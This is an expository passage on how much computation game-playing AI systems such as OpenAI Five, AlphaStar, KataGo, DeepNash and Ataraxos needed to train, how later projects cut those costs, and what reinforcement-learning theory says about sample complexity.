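Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019, and the game, the network and the inputs all changed during that time. Restarting every two weeks or so was not practical, so OpenAI developed methods it called *surgery* to carry the trained weights across each change. For example, suppose a layer computes y = Wx from inputs x, and the team adds new inputs, such as the time until certain creatures appear on the map. The new layer uses the matrix [W 0], which keeps the old weights and sets the weights for the new inputs to zero. The network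 plays exactly as before at first, and training then moves the new weights away from zero if the inputs are useful.

When the team doubled the network's memory layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units, it could not set the new weights to zero, because the new units would have stayed identical to one another throughout training. It used small random weights instead, as large as it could make them without a noticeable loss of skill. The team phased in many rule changes by gradually raising the share of training games that used them from zero to 100%. Until then, a script had decided when to pay for a dead hero's immediate return. When the team gave this decision to the network without phasing it in, the network used the option badly. Its whole strategy adapted to games full of such mistakes, and its skill dropped significantly.

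The team made more than 20 successful changes in this way. One of them moved the agent to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match with OG.

### What one clean run cost

Berner and colleagues measured computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. By the day of the OG match, OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations.

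Between May and July 2019, the team trained a new agent, Rerun, from random weights, using only the final version of the game, network and code. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth as much as OpenAI Five, and won over 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five's final version. It was still improving when the team stopped training it. Continuing from old weights had saved a lot of time, since 20 fresh starts of two months each would have taken 40 months, but it also left OpenAI Five at a lower level than a fresh start could reach.

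The difference of 620 petaflop/s-days roughly measures the computation used for development. It covers training on versions of the game that were later replaced, changes that the team later reversed, and settings that the team tested on the live agent because it had no spare hardware for separate runs. Rerun avoided all this because the long run had already shown what worked. A group that wants to reproduce a finished system should expect to use about as much computation as Rerun, whereas a group that faces an unfamiliar game should expect to use more to find out what works.

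Developing OpenAI Five took more computing than the total of 620. Berner and colleagues note that their total starts from the last time they chose to train from scratch and omits the small studies and false starts that any project needs. If they had restarted halfway through, they would have published a much smaller number for the same amount of computing. They recommend taking the figure for OpenAI Five "with a large grain of salt", but not the one for Rerun.

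Both figures cover only the network updates, which took about 30 per cent of the money. Another 30 per cent went on GPUs that chose the agent's actions, 30 per cent on CPUs that ran the game and 10 per cent on everything else. Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days come to 1.3 × 10²² operations, about half the 2.7 × 10²² for AlphaGo Zero's short run. But the AlphaGo Zero figure covers self-play and leaves out the updates, so the two totals measure different parts of the work.

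By its 42nd day, Rerun had completed 54,000 cycles of 32 updates. Each update used 983,040 time steps, and Rerun used nearly every step only once. A step is 0.133 seconds of one team's play, so this comes to about 7,000 years of practice.

### AlphaStar and its league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races, which have different units and need different strategies. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units.

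Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, began with imitation learning on 971,000 recorded human games, or roughly 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. The networks trained on these games alone reached an average rating above 84 per cent of ranked players. Reinforcement learning produced the remaining improvement, with a penalty whenever an agent's action probabilities moved away from the imitation network's.

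Ordinary self-play can go in circles in this game, because strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. An agent that always trains against its latest self can cycle through such strategies indefinitely, learning to beat its current opponent and forgetting how to beat earlier ones. The usual remedy is to train against all past versions equally, but an agent already beats most of them nearly every time, so it learns little from those games.

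DeepMind trained its agents against a *league*, a growing collection of frozen copies of agents. The league contained almost 900 players by the end. Agent A met opponent B with a probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is A's chance of beating B and p is a positive number that sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Agent A never met an opponent it was certain to beat. With p = 1, an opponent that A beats 30 per cent of the time comes up seven times as often as one it beats 90 per cent of the time.

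Twelve agents trained at once:

- Three *main agents*, one for each race, were the ones DeepMind meant to test against people. They played 35 per cent of their games against the current main agents and 50 per cent against the league by the formula above. The remaining 15 per cent went to past versions they could no longer beat and to old exploiters.
- Three *main exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. When one of them beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or ran out of time, the system added a copy to the league and returned the exploiter to the imitation network's weights.
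- Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. They had a one in four chance of returning to the imitation weights each time they added a copy.

Each agent used 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days, so the league's 12 agents used 12 × 32 × 44 = 16,896 TPU-days. Half of the TPUs chose actions in 16,000 simultaneous games per agent, and the other half updated the network. Each agent also needed the equivalent of about 150 CPUs with 28 cores each to run the games, or about 79,000 CPU-days for the whole league. The league's TPU-days are not comparable with AlphaZero's, because third-generation TPUs were much more powerful than the first-generation TPUs that generated AlphaZero's games.

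Nine of the twelve agents were exploiters, so three quarters of the hardware went into producing opponents. Experiments by Vinyals and colleagues suggest that this was worthwhile. With main agents alone, their test rating was 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Agents trained by self-play alone were rated almost as high as agents that also trained against past opponents, 1,519 against 1,540, but had a much lower win rate against their most difficult past opponents. These tests were far smaller than the real run, using one map, one race and at most 10 billion steps. The full league also used more computation than its smaller versions, so the tests do not show whether training fewer agents for longer on the same hardware would have worked as well.

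Each agent in the final version of AlphaStar trained on about 1,100 years of play in 44 days. Its learning system processed about 50,000 steps a second and used every step twice, so it received about 25,000 new steps a second, or 95 billion in total. Each step covered about 0.37 seconds of play on average. The often-quoted figure of 200 years per agent is for an earlier version, which DeepMind presented in January 2019.

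DeepMind tested the three main agents under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online service. All three reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with ratings above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. They were in the top 0.5 per cent after 27 days of league training and the top 0.15 per cent after 44 days. The final agents played only 30 games per race, against opponents who did not know they were playing an AI. Vinyals and colleagues note that the test did not measure how well people could exploit the agents by playing them repeatedly. Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar did not have to beat a reigning champion.

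### Why some games need more practice

A long game gives the learner less information per move. Berner and colleagues put a typical game at 80 moves in chess, 150 in Go and about 20,000 steps in Dota 2, and each game may end in a single win or loss. Rerun initially multiplied a reward's weight by 0.9993 for every step of delay. A reward three minutes away kept about a third of its weight, but a result 20,000 steps away kept less than a millionth. OpenAI Five initially reduced the weight about three times as fast. Neither agent could easily have learned its opening play from wins alone. The team also gave smaller rewards for events such as collecting resources, and found them important for training. This made the problem easier but built some knowledge of the game into the rewards.

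The number of possible actions affects how long an agent takes to find a good plan by chance. A chess position has about 35 legal moves and a Go position about 250. OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, and AlphaStar among about 10²⁶. Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, so training discourages it from building them before it learns to use them well. The human games gave AlphaStar examples of good plans.

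The number of possible positions in a game is a poor guide to how much computation training takes. Plaat gives 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi, yet AlphaZero passed the best shogi program in less than half the time it took to pass the best chess program. This may be partly because Stockfish, the chess program, was harder to beat than Elmo, the shogi program. The computation needed to pass the best program depends heavily on how strong that program is.

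Hidden information also increases the computation needed. A StarCraft or Dota player doesn't know where the enemy's units are, which makes it hard to compute the consequences of a move. Neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five used tree search, so they lacked the training labels that search gives AlphaGo Zero at every position. They also needed a memory of what they had seen, and the memory layer holds 84 per cent of OpenAI Five's 159 million weights.

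Training takes even more computation when strategies beat each other in a cycle, because the agent must keep playing opponents it has already learned to beat. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its games against older versions of itself. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero, which trained without any such precaution, showed none of the swings or forgetting that earlier researchers had warned of.

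Chance can make learning more efficient. Tesauro argued that the dice helped TD-Gammon by forcing it into varied positions even when its own play was narrow, and by helping to bring every game to an end, even between random players. The dice also made the value of a position change smoothly. A small change on the board makes only a small change in the probability of winning, whereas in chess moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss.

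### How far the records can be trusted as prices

Each of these runs proves that its level of play can be reached with the resources it used, since one success is enough. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess from scratch and surpassed Stockfish with 44 million training games.

None of these results proves that so much computing was necessary. Someone would have to train with less and fail, and the developers had little reason to try that once they had won. Most of the records also cover only a single run, so they don't show how much the result would vary with different random starting weights. The game, algorithm, hardware and team all changed from one system to the next, so comparing AlphaStar with AlphaZero cannot separate the computing needed for StarCraft from the computing needed for the method used to learn it.

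The best evidence that the large runs used more computation than they needed comes from OpenAI's own tests. The clearest case is Rerun, which produced a better agent with a fifth of the computation. The team also compared batch sizes in early training. A batch eight times as large reached the same skill in 2.5 times fewer updates, so it used about three times as much data. OpenAI accepted this because training finished sooner. It estimated that Rerun would have taken five months instead of two with the smaller batch. The slower run would have needed less than a third of the computation on these figures. The gap in data use may close later in training, since the benefit of large batches seemed to grow with skill. The team also had not tuned its settings separately for each batch size.

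Reusing data would not have reduced the computing needed. When Berner and colleagues trained on each step two or three times, learning took about twice as long, and with eight uses some agents never learned to play competently. Their results apply to PPO, which works best on fresh experience, and to the first week or so of training.

Tuning is the largest unknown. Berner and colleagues say that they set many details "for historical reasons" or after preliminary tests, and they do not claim that the settings were optimal. DeepMind did not publish the number of trial runs behind AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero or AlphaStar. Such trials mean that the first success took more computing than the published figure, but if some settings remained poorly tuned, a later group could match the result with less. The KataGo and ELF OpenGo projects tested this second possibility in Go.

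## Repeating the large runs for less

ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, trained on 2,000 V100 GPUs. Its final network came from 13 to 14 days into the run, after about 74 GPU-years of computing. KataGo, which also started from random play and used no human games, overtook that network after 19 days on 26 or 27 V100s, or about 1.4 GPU-years. ELF used about 53 times as much computing, which Wu, who developed KataGo at the trading firm Jane Street, rounds to 50. His count of self-play evaluations, weighted by network size, also gives a ratio of about 50.

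The two runs are unusually easy to compare because both used the same type of processor and ended with networks of the same size. The programs also played each other in three 400-game matches on a single GPU. KataGo won 239 games when both sides used 1,600 simulations a move, 246 at about nine seconds a move, and 254 at 7.5 seconds a move.

AlphaZero is harder to compare because TPU-years and GPU-years are not equivalent. Estimates of its computing use also differ. Wu puts its main Go run at about 41 TPU-years, roughly twice the 7,100 TPU-days (about 19 TPU-years) that follow from DeepMind's 2017 figures. The comparison with Leela Zero is even rougher. KataGo is about ten times as efficient by this comparison, but bugs slowed the first 10 to 15 per cent of Leela Zero's run, which inflates the factor early on. Leela Zero's larger final network and its free use of ELF's data have the opposite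 effect.

KataGo began with a small network and switched to a larger one each time the larger one, trained in parallel on the same games, had caught up. The table gives the rating of the best network of each size, relative to ELF's final network, which is set at 0.

| Blocks × channels | Training day | Games so far | Rating | Rough level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 96 | 0.75 | 0.4 million | −1,276 | strong or top amateur |
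| 10 × 128 | 1.75 | 1.0 million | −850 | strong professional |
| 15 × 192 | 7.5 | 2.5 million | −329 | superhuman |
| 20 × 256 | 19 | 4.2 million | +76 | superhuman |

The run used about 20 GPUs for its first two days, so it reached strong professional level after about 35 GPU-days. It became superhuman within about 190 GPU-days, and the remaining 60 per cent of its computing added the last 405 rating points. Wu adds that several people have used his code to reach strong amateur level on a single GPU within days.

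KataGo played almost as many games as AlphaGo Zero did in its short run, although about half of KataGo's games were on boards smaller than 19 by 19. The two programs never played each other, so nobody can say how many games each needed to reach the same level. But KataGo evidently saved computation mainly by using less of it per game.

### What KataGo changed

**Playout cap randomisation.** "Playout" is another word for simulation. Each game gives a policy label for every move but only one result, worth at most one bit of information, so policy and value training benefit from different uses of a fixed amount of computation. An informal test from the Leela Zero project suggested that policy training works best near AlphaZero's 800 simulations a move, because a much shorter search seldom departs from the network's own probabilities, so the policy learns little from it. Value training would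 do better with short searches and more games. The first AlphaGo's value network learned from games that the program played without search.

KataGo runs a full search on a random quarter of its moves and a fast search on the rest, and it trains only on positions that had the full search. The search limits were 600 and 100 simulations at first, and rose to 1,000 and 200 after two days. A 200-move game with 1,000 simulations on every move takes 200,000 in total and yields 200 policy labels and one game result. Mixing full and fast searches reduces the total to 80,000, so the same computation produces 2.5 games, with 125 policy labels and 2.5 results.

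**Forced playouts and target pruning.** Wu noticed that when the random noise at the top of AlphaZero's search tree turned up a good move, the move often looked bad at its first evaluation, and the search then dropped it. KataGo therefore guarantees each move that the search tries a minimum number of simulations:

minimum = √(2 × P × total simulations)

P is the move's probability after noise is added. A move with a P of 5 per cent gets at least 10 simulations in a search of 1,000.

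But most noise moves are bad, and if one receives 10 of 1,000 simulations, the network would learn to play it 1 per cent of the time. So before KataGo stores the training label, it removes the extra simulations that the ordinary search formula would not have chosen. If the move turned out to be good, its simulations stay. AlphaZero used the same simulation counts for exploration and for training, and pruning separates the two.

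With 3 by 3 filters, information from one corner of the board has to pass through many layers to reach another. This matters in Go because some tactics link distant areas. In a ko, for example, a player has to make a threat somewhere else before recapturing a stone. KataGo addresses this with global pooling. At two or three places in the network, it takes the average and the maximum of some channels over the whole board and uses them to adjust the other channels at every point. Wu suggests that this should help in other strategy games too, since strong players prefer simple moves anywhere on the board when they are ahead and complicated ones when they are behind.

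KataGo's network also predicts the opponent's next move. This prediction has a weight of 0.15 in the loss, and the program never uses it to play. The opponent's move gives the network a second label for each position with almost no extra computation. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu had found that predicting it helped a Facebook Go program that learned from human games, and KataGo uses the same method when training on self-play games.

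The network also predicts who will own each point of the board at the end of the game, and the winning margin. These targets help with the credit assignment problem. Suppose a player loses because of a misjudgement in one corner. From the result alone, the network can learn that its evaluation was wrong, but not where. The ownership target produces a large error in that corner and small errors elsewhere. To get these labels, KataGo plays every game to the end. Instead of resigning, it shortens its searches once one side's winning chances have stayed below 5 per cent for five turns.

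**Go-specific inputs.** The network's input includes facts it would otherwise have to compute from the stones: how many empty points adjoin each group, which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder (a forced sequence of threats), and which areas are safe whatever the opponent does.

### Where the 50-fold saving came from

Wu trained KataGo in ten shorter runs of about two days each. Each run left out one component or, for the search, used a fixed number of simulations. The table gives the ratings after the same amount of self-play computation. The factor is how many times as much training a run needs to reach a given rating without the component.

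| Removed | Rating | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Playout cap randomisation | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | 1,276 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Prediction of ownership and score | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and endgame shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55 |

The six factors multiply to about 9.1. The first four techniques, which could transfer to other games, account for a factor of 3.6, and the two that depend on Go account for 2.6. The 50-fold total is about 5.5 times the product from the ablation runs.

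Part of the gap probably comes from the length of the runs. Global pooling, target pruning and predicting the opponent's reply made little difference early on and more later, so Wu suspects that their factors would have been larger over 19 days. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the techniques are independent. If two techniques have similar effects, removing either one may do little harm because the other remains, which makes both factors too small.

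The ablations did not cover every difference between KataGo and ELF. ELF spent 1,600 simulations on every move, while KataGo averaged 225 at first and 400 later, and the ablation runs with a fixed search tried only 100 to 600. If 1,600 is far more than training needs, ELF wasted computation that could not be measured from these runs. All of the runs also started with a small network, so they do not show how much KataGo saved by starting with one that needs about a twenty-fourth as much computation per evaluation as the full-sized network. Wu attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering, but he could not check this because he had no way to rebuild a system of thousands of GPUs.

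David Wu did not tune KataGo's new parts very carefully. He mostly guessed the weights of the extra prediction targets because he could afford only a few test runs. Better tuning would presumably have made KataGo even cheaper to train.

Norelli and Panconesi (2021) object in *OLIVAW* that KataGo reduced its computation by reintroducing human knowledge through Go-specific inputs and targets. By the ablation figures, these account for a factor of 2.6, so a saving of nearly 20-fold would remain without them.

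### Stratego: DeepNash and Ataraxos

KataGo kept AlphaZero's basic method. A later team working on the board game Stratego replaced the method and used fewer games, at a lower cost per game.

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 by 10 board, and a piece's type usually stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, whereas a Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different hands, few enough for a program to reason about all of them. DeepMind (2022) judged that tree search would not scale to Stratego and built DeepNash, an agent that does not use tree search.

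DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted Stratego games against people on the website Gravon in April 2022. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, New York University, Stanford and MIT later developed Ataraxos. Their preprint appeared in November 2025, and *Nature* published the paper on 30 September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*). *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a 20-game series in which Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has topped the rankings for more than 600 weeks.

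Niemeijer had an incentive to try hard, since he was offered $1,000 for taking part, another $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He also had three weeks, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the team's archive of the games, notes that another three-time world champion, Vincent de Boer, considered this a large handicap for the program. Still, the match was only 20 games against one person. The team calculates that a program no better than Niemeijer would have done this well less than three times in 10,000, but this assumes the games were independent, and the team says they were not. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

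### How Ataraxos learns

In a game with hidden information, a good player has to vary their play, because an opponent can exploit a predictable bluff. Ordinary self-play is bad at finding the right mixture of strategies, because it can cycle through them, as in StarCraft. In rock-paper-scissors, the right mixture is to play each move a third of the time, but an agent that keeps learning to beat its latest self may never settle on it.

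Sokota and colleagues slow these swings with two brakes, and they call the method dynamically damped self-play. The loss for choosing moves is

−min(r·δ, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·δ) + 0.1·KL(π, π_old) + α·KL(π, ρ)

Here δ is the move's *advantage*, an estimate of how much better it turned out than the network predicted, and r is the network's current probability for the move divided by the probability it gave the move when the game was played. The first term makes moves with a positive advantage more likely, but it stops rewarding the change once r has moved by 20 per cent. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The second term keeps the new policy π close to the one that generated the games. The third pulls π towards a fixed policy ρ that picks a random piece and moves it at random.

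Ataraxos reduces both its pull towards random play and its learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, during training. The pull, α, is 0.05 divided by the iteration number to the power 0.3, so it falls to 0.002 by the end of training, after about 42,000 iterations. The learning rate stays at its maximum for about 2,300 iterations, then falls to a twentieth of that by about iteration 35,000. The team compares the randomness in the policy to a reserve of energy. When they removed it too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, then became predictable and stopped learning, and when they removed it too slowly, the agent stayed weak.

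The other big saving comes from discarding data. Ataraxos trains on a move only if the absolute value of its advantage is in the top quarter and at least 0.01. The other moves turned out about as expected, so training on them adds little. This *advantage filtering* cut the time for each iteration by a factor of about 2.5. Ataraxos also learned more per game with the filter and ended up stronger, even though it trained on fewer moves. The researchers do not claim to understand why.

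They tested the filter and the two schedules by removing each in turn, over three training runs with different random starts, and each removal changed the results materially. They did not retune the other settings after a removal, so these tests measure what each part does in the finished design. The paper gives no factors like KataGo's. A separate network learns to arrange the pieces at the start of the game, and replacing it with random arrangements flattened the whole learning curve.

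Finally, the team wrote a Stratego simulator that runs on the same GPUs as the network. Each GPU played 1,536 games at once. The simulator can also reconstruct any recent position during training, which saves the memory needed to store past positions. It was designed for about 10 million moves a second. Over the week's run, Ataraxos averaged only about 21,500 moves a second per GPU, so running the game took almost none of the time, and the network's speed limited training. For OpenAI Five, running the game had been one of the main expenses.

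### Search with hidden pieces

Ataraxos also searches before it moves, which requires a guess at the opponent's hidden pieces. The team trained a *belief network* for this on self-play games, where the true pieces are known. The network predicts the hidden pieces one after another, given everything the player has seen.

For each move, the program draws a set of possible arrangements from the belief network. It tries every legal move in each of them, uses the move network to play both sides for the rest of a 40-move continuation, and averages the network's predicted results. It runs 1,000 such continuations. Then it makes one more damped update, for this position only, and draws its move from the updated probabilities. A small gain raises a move's probability by a large factor. If two moves were equally likely before the search, and one comes out 0.02 better on the scale from −1 to +1 (one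 percentage point of winning chance), it becomes about 2.5 times as likely as the other.

| Version | Elo | Seconds per move on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 | 0.004 |
| Full search | 2,218 | 1.26 |
| 200 continuations of 10 moves | 2,169 | 0.26 |
| Belief from random play instead of the trained network | 2,148 | 1.07 |
| No pull towards the trained policy | 1,733 | 1.26 |

Search adds about 120 Elo points, enough to win about two games in three against the version without it, and the trained belief network accounts for more than half of that gain. The margins of error on the search versions are mostly 15 to 45 points, so small differences between rows mean little. In the last row, search without a penalty for straying from the trained policy made the program far worse than no search. According to Sokota and colleagues, this search exploited quirks of the program's own move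 network that other opponents do not share.

Most of the strength therefore comes from training. In Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side, the network without search beat three of the four top-ranked players over 50 games each. Niemeijer lost to it 26 to 21, with three draws. With search, the program beat him 31 to 14, with five draws, although he already had 50 games to study its habits. The Barrage agent took about 50 H100-days to train, including its belief network.

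### Fewer games, and cheaper games

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 5.5 billion | 163 million | 34 |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion | 100 to 200 |
| Training examples per game | 900 to 1,800 | about 310 | 3 to 6 |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2 to 3 months | 16 H100s for a week, 4 more for 4 days | |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 | roughly 500 |

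DeepNash played 34 times as many games as Ataraxos and cost 500 times as much, so each game cost about 15 times as much. DeepNash's games cost $550 to $820 per million, and Ataraxos's about $50. DeepNash's 5.5 billion games would have cost about $270,000 at Ataraxos's price, and Ataraxos's 163 million games would have cost $90,000 to $130,000 at DeepNash's. Playing fewer games therefore contributed more to the savings than the lower price per game, but neither change alone would have brought the cost below $8,000.

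Part of the factor of 15 comes from Ataraxos training on three to six times fewer examples per game, which is about what one would expect from a filter that discards at least three quarters of the moves. The remaining factor of roughly 2.5 to 5 is in the cost of an example, and newer hardware could explain all of it. An hour on one of DeepNash's TPU nodes costs about $2 and an hour on an H100 about $2.50, but the H100 is a much more recent chip. If it did five times as much useful work per hour as a TPU node, the saving in operations would be closer to 100-fold than 500-fold.

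The cost estimate for DeepNash is uncertain because its paper gives the number of TPU nodes but not the training time. The paper's corresponding author supplied the figure of two to three months and the type of TPU from memory when the Ataraxos team asked. An error in these details would change the estimated cost in proportion, but it would have to be a factor of ten to change the overall comparison. The counts of games and examples do not depend on these details.

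Ataraxos and DeepNash have never played each other. The Ataraxos team asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever it needed, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked, so the evidence comparing them is indirect. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, and Niemeijer was among those who beat it. Sokota and colleagues also argue that DeepNash's record on Gravon overstates its strength, because the best players had left the site by 2022 and its opponents did not know they were playing a fixed program. They are a rival team, but the results against people also suggest that Ataraxos is stronger, despite its smaller budget. The 500-fold figure therefore probably understates the saving at equal strength.

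### One notebook, one month

Norelli and Panconesi trained OLIVAW, a program for the board game Othello, on Google's free Colaboratory service. Nineteen friends and colleagues lent their accounts to generate games. The run lasted 30 days and produced about 50,000 games. At 6 to 30 seconds a game, self-play would have taken between 3.5 and 17 days on a single Nvidia K80, a GPU that the service then offered.

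OLIVAW follows AlphaGo Zero, but with a smaller network and 100 simulations a move at first, rising to 400. Its main change is to get more training data from each game. It trains on the positions that occurred in its games and on an equal number that its search looked at often but did not play. These extra positions have no game result, so OLIVAW labels them with the search's value estimate. The search can misjudge what happens beyond the depth it reaches. But in a game with several mistakes, the final result is almost no guide to the value of an early position, so mixing the two kinds of label may work better than using either alone.

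OLIVAW lost its first match to Alessandro Di Mattei, then Italian champion, after two draws. The team saw that it was failing to win from winning positions near the end, and from then on let it play all of its training games to the last move. It won the return match 4–0, then lost 2–1 to Michele Borassi, a former world champion. It was roughly level with Edax, a strong conventional program, when it looked at 10,000 positions a move and Edax looked at millions. OLIVAW therefore came close to the level of the best humans after 50,000 games, but conventional programs had already beaten the Othello world champion in the 1990s. Othello also has a smaller board than Go and only about ten legal moves at a time. The hundredfold gap in games between OLIVAW and AlphaGo Zero is therefore weak evidence about which of them learned more efficiently. It is also unclear which of OLIVAW's changes helped,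 because the team did only one run and lacked the resources for ablations.

A project on Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two armies spread across a partly hidden map, took almost the opposite approach. Its agent reached first place on a public ranking of more than 5,000 players, with a compute budget that Straka and Schmid call modest in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. The development account, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, reports 199 wins to 70 against the two best human players after 260 billion training steps, more than Ataraxos's 208 billion. The agent was therefore no more sample-efficient than the large runs. Its compute budget could stay small because the game ran on the same chip as the network, in a simulator 10,000 times as fast as before.

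Straka and Schmid kept a plain policy-gradient method. They also left out imitation of human games, extra rewards for intermediate progress and a population of opponents, all of which earlier systems had used. Researchers had long assumed that hidden-information games needed algorithms built from game theory. A study co-authored by Sokota, which MIT News covered in June 2026, found that general-purpose methods sometimes do better. If so, some of the expense of the first runs went on techniques that the games did not require.

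### What a later team inherits

KataGo passed ELF with a fiftieth of the computation, so the other 98 per cent was not necessary for that level of play. The first team could not necessarily have known this, and the two main cases differ on whether it could have.

Most of KataGo's parts were available when AlphaZero trained. Human-designed inputs for Go networks are older than AlphaGo, and Tian and Zhu published the opponent's-reply target in 2016. DeepMind left such parts out to show that a general method could do without them, and ELF was built to reproduce that method. Some of the waste in those runs was therefore needed for the demonstration. By contrast, DeepMind could not have used Ataraxos's damped updates, search method or filter for DeepNash in 2022. The theory behind the updates dates from 2023, the search method from 2024 and the filter from a self-driving study of 2025.

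A later team also knows that the goal is reachable, which helps it work out why a program is learning poorly. When a first attempt stops improving, the cause may be a bug, a poor setting or a limit of the method, and the team can only find out through more experiments. The developers of Leela Zero could be fairly confident that a program that learned too slowly had a bug, because AlphaGo Zero had already shown what the method could do. OpenAI's Rerun, in which the same people used the same method, cost a fifth as much as the original, which gives a rough idea of how much such hindsight saves. A much larger saving probably also comes from new ideas or better hardware.

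The low prices are also incomplete. If KataGo's ten ablation runs used as many GPUs as the main run did in its first two days, they took about 400 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the main run. The $8,000 for Ataraxos covers only the final training, and its settings, such as a limit of 0.267 on gradient size, appear to have been chosen after earlier trials. Projects that tried to reach the same level on a small budget and failed have mostly gone unpublished, so the successes do not show how often a small budget is enough.

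## What theory says about learning from reward

Training records don't show how much practice a game requires. To study this, theorists define a class of problems and prove how much experience any learner would need on the hardest problem in the class.

Theorists study *sample complexity*, the number of environment steps a learner needs before its policy is, with high probability, within a margin ε of the best possible one. Their results are precise for very small problems and become less precise as the problems resemble real games more closely.

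### Small problems written out in full

The sharpest results concern problems small enough to write out as a table, with a row for every pair of a position and an action. The learner does not know how likely an action is to lead from one position to another, but it has a simulator that it can set to any position, where it can try any action any number of times. It therefore never has to reach a position through its own play. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as an idealised setting that separates the difficulty of learning from the difficulty of exploring.

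For such a problem, the number of samples needed is of the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

S is the number of positions and A the number of actions available in each. The discount factor, γ, is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. Rewards matter up to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), and ε is measured on the same scale.

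The third power comes from how errors build up. A prediction of future reward can be wrong by as much as 1/(1 − γ), and an error at one step carries over into about 1/(1 − γ) others. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so the number of samples needed grows with the square of the product of these two factors, which is a fourth power. Chen and colleagues show that this is too pessimistic, because the randomness of a whole run of play is limited and its steps cannot all be as noisy as the noisiest one. Their argument lowers the fourth power to a third, which makes the bound a hundred times smaller at γ = 0.99.

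Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, published the formula for the number of samples needed to estimate the value of every action, and argued that no method could do better. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, point out gaps in the proof of a 2013 version of this lower bound. They then prove upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant factor for learners that decide in advance how often to sample each state-action pair.

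For a made-up game with 1,000 positions, 10 actions in each, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 (1 per cent of the largest possible total), the formula gives 10,000 × 1,000,000, or 10 billion, samples. Zurek and Chen's guarantee also includes an explicit constant and a logarithm, which together multiply this by about 20,000 if the learner may fail one time in 20. Most of that factor probably reflects slack in the proof. Allowing only one failure in 1,000 would increase the number of samples by about a quarter, and halving ε would quadruple it.

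Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so it has about 7 × 10¹⁷² pairs of a position and a move. With γ = 0.995, for games of about 200 moves, and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁸¹ samples. AlphaGo Zero's short run took only about 10⁹ environment steps. The formula is useless here because it treats every position as unrelated to every other. A tabular learner learns nothing about a position from the same position with one distant stone moved, whereas a neural network usually gives the two similar values.

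### The combination lock

A simulator that can start from any position also hides the difficulty of reaching the positions worth learning about. Theorists illustrate this with the *combination lock*, in which the agent must choose correctly among A moves H times in a row and receives a reward only at the end. One wrong move puts it on a path with no reward. An agent that plays at random succeeds with probability 1/Aᴴ, so it needs Aᴴ attempts on average to get its first reward.

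| Choices per move (A) | Correct moves in a row (H) | Attempts with random play | Attempts with directed exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | at most about 20 |
| 35 | 5 | 53 million | at most about 175 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | at most about 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | at most about 100 |

The last column describes an agent that can see whether it is still on the right path, remembers what it has tried, and returns each time to the furthest point it has reached to test an untried move. It solves the lock one move at a time, so it needs at most about A attempts per move. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) has a version of the lock in which a diver must steer the same way at each of N levels to reach a chest on the sea floor. Random play needs 2ᴺ episodes on average, while an agent that plans its exploration needs at most N, and (N + 1)/2 on average,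 which is 25.5 when N is 50.

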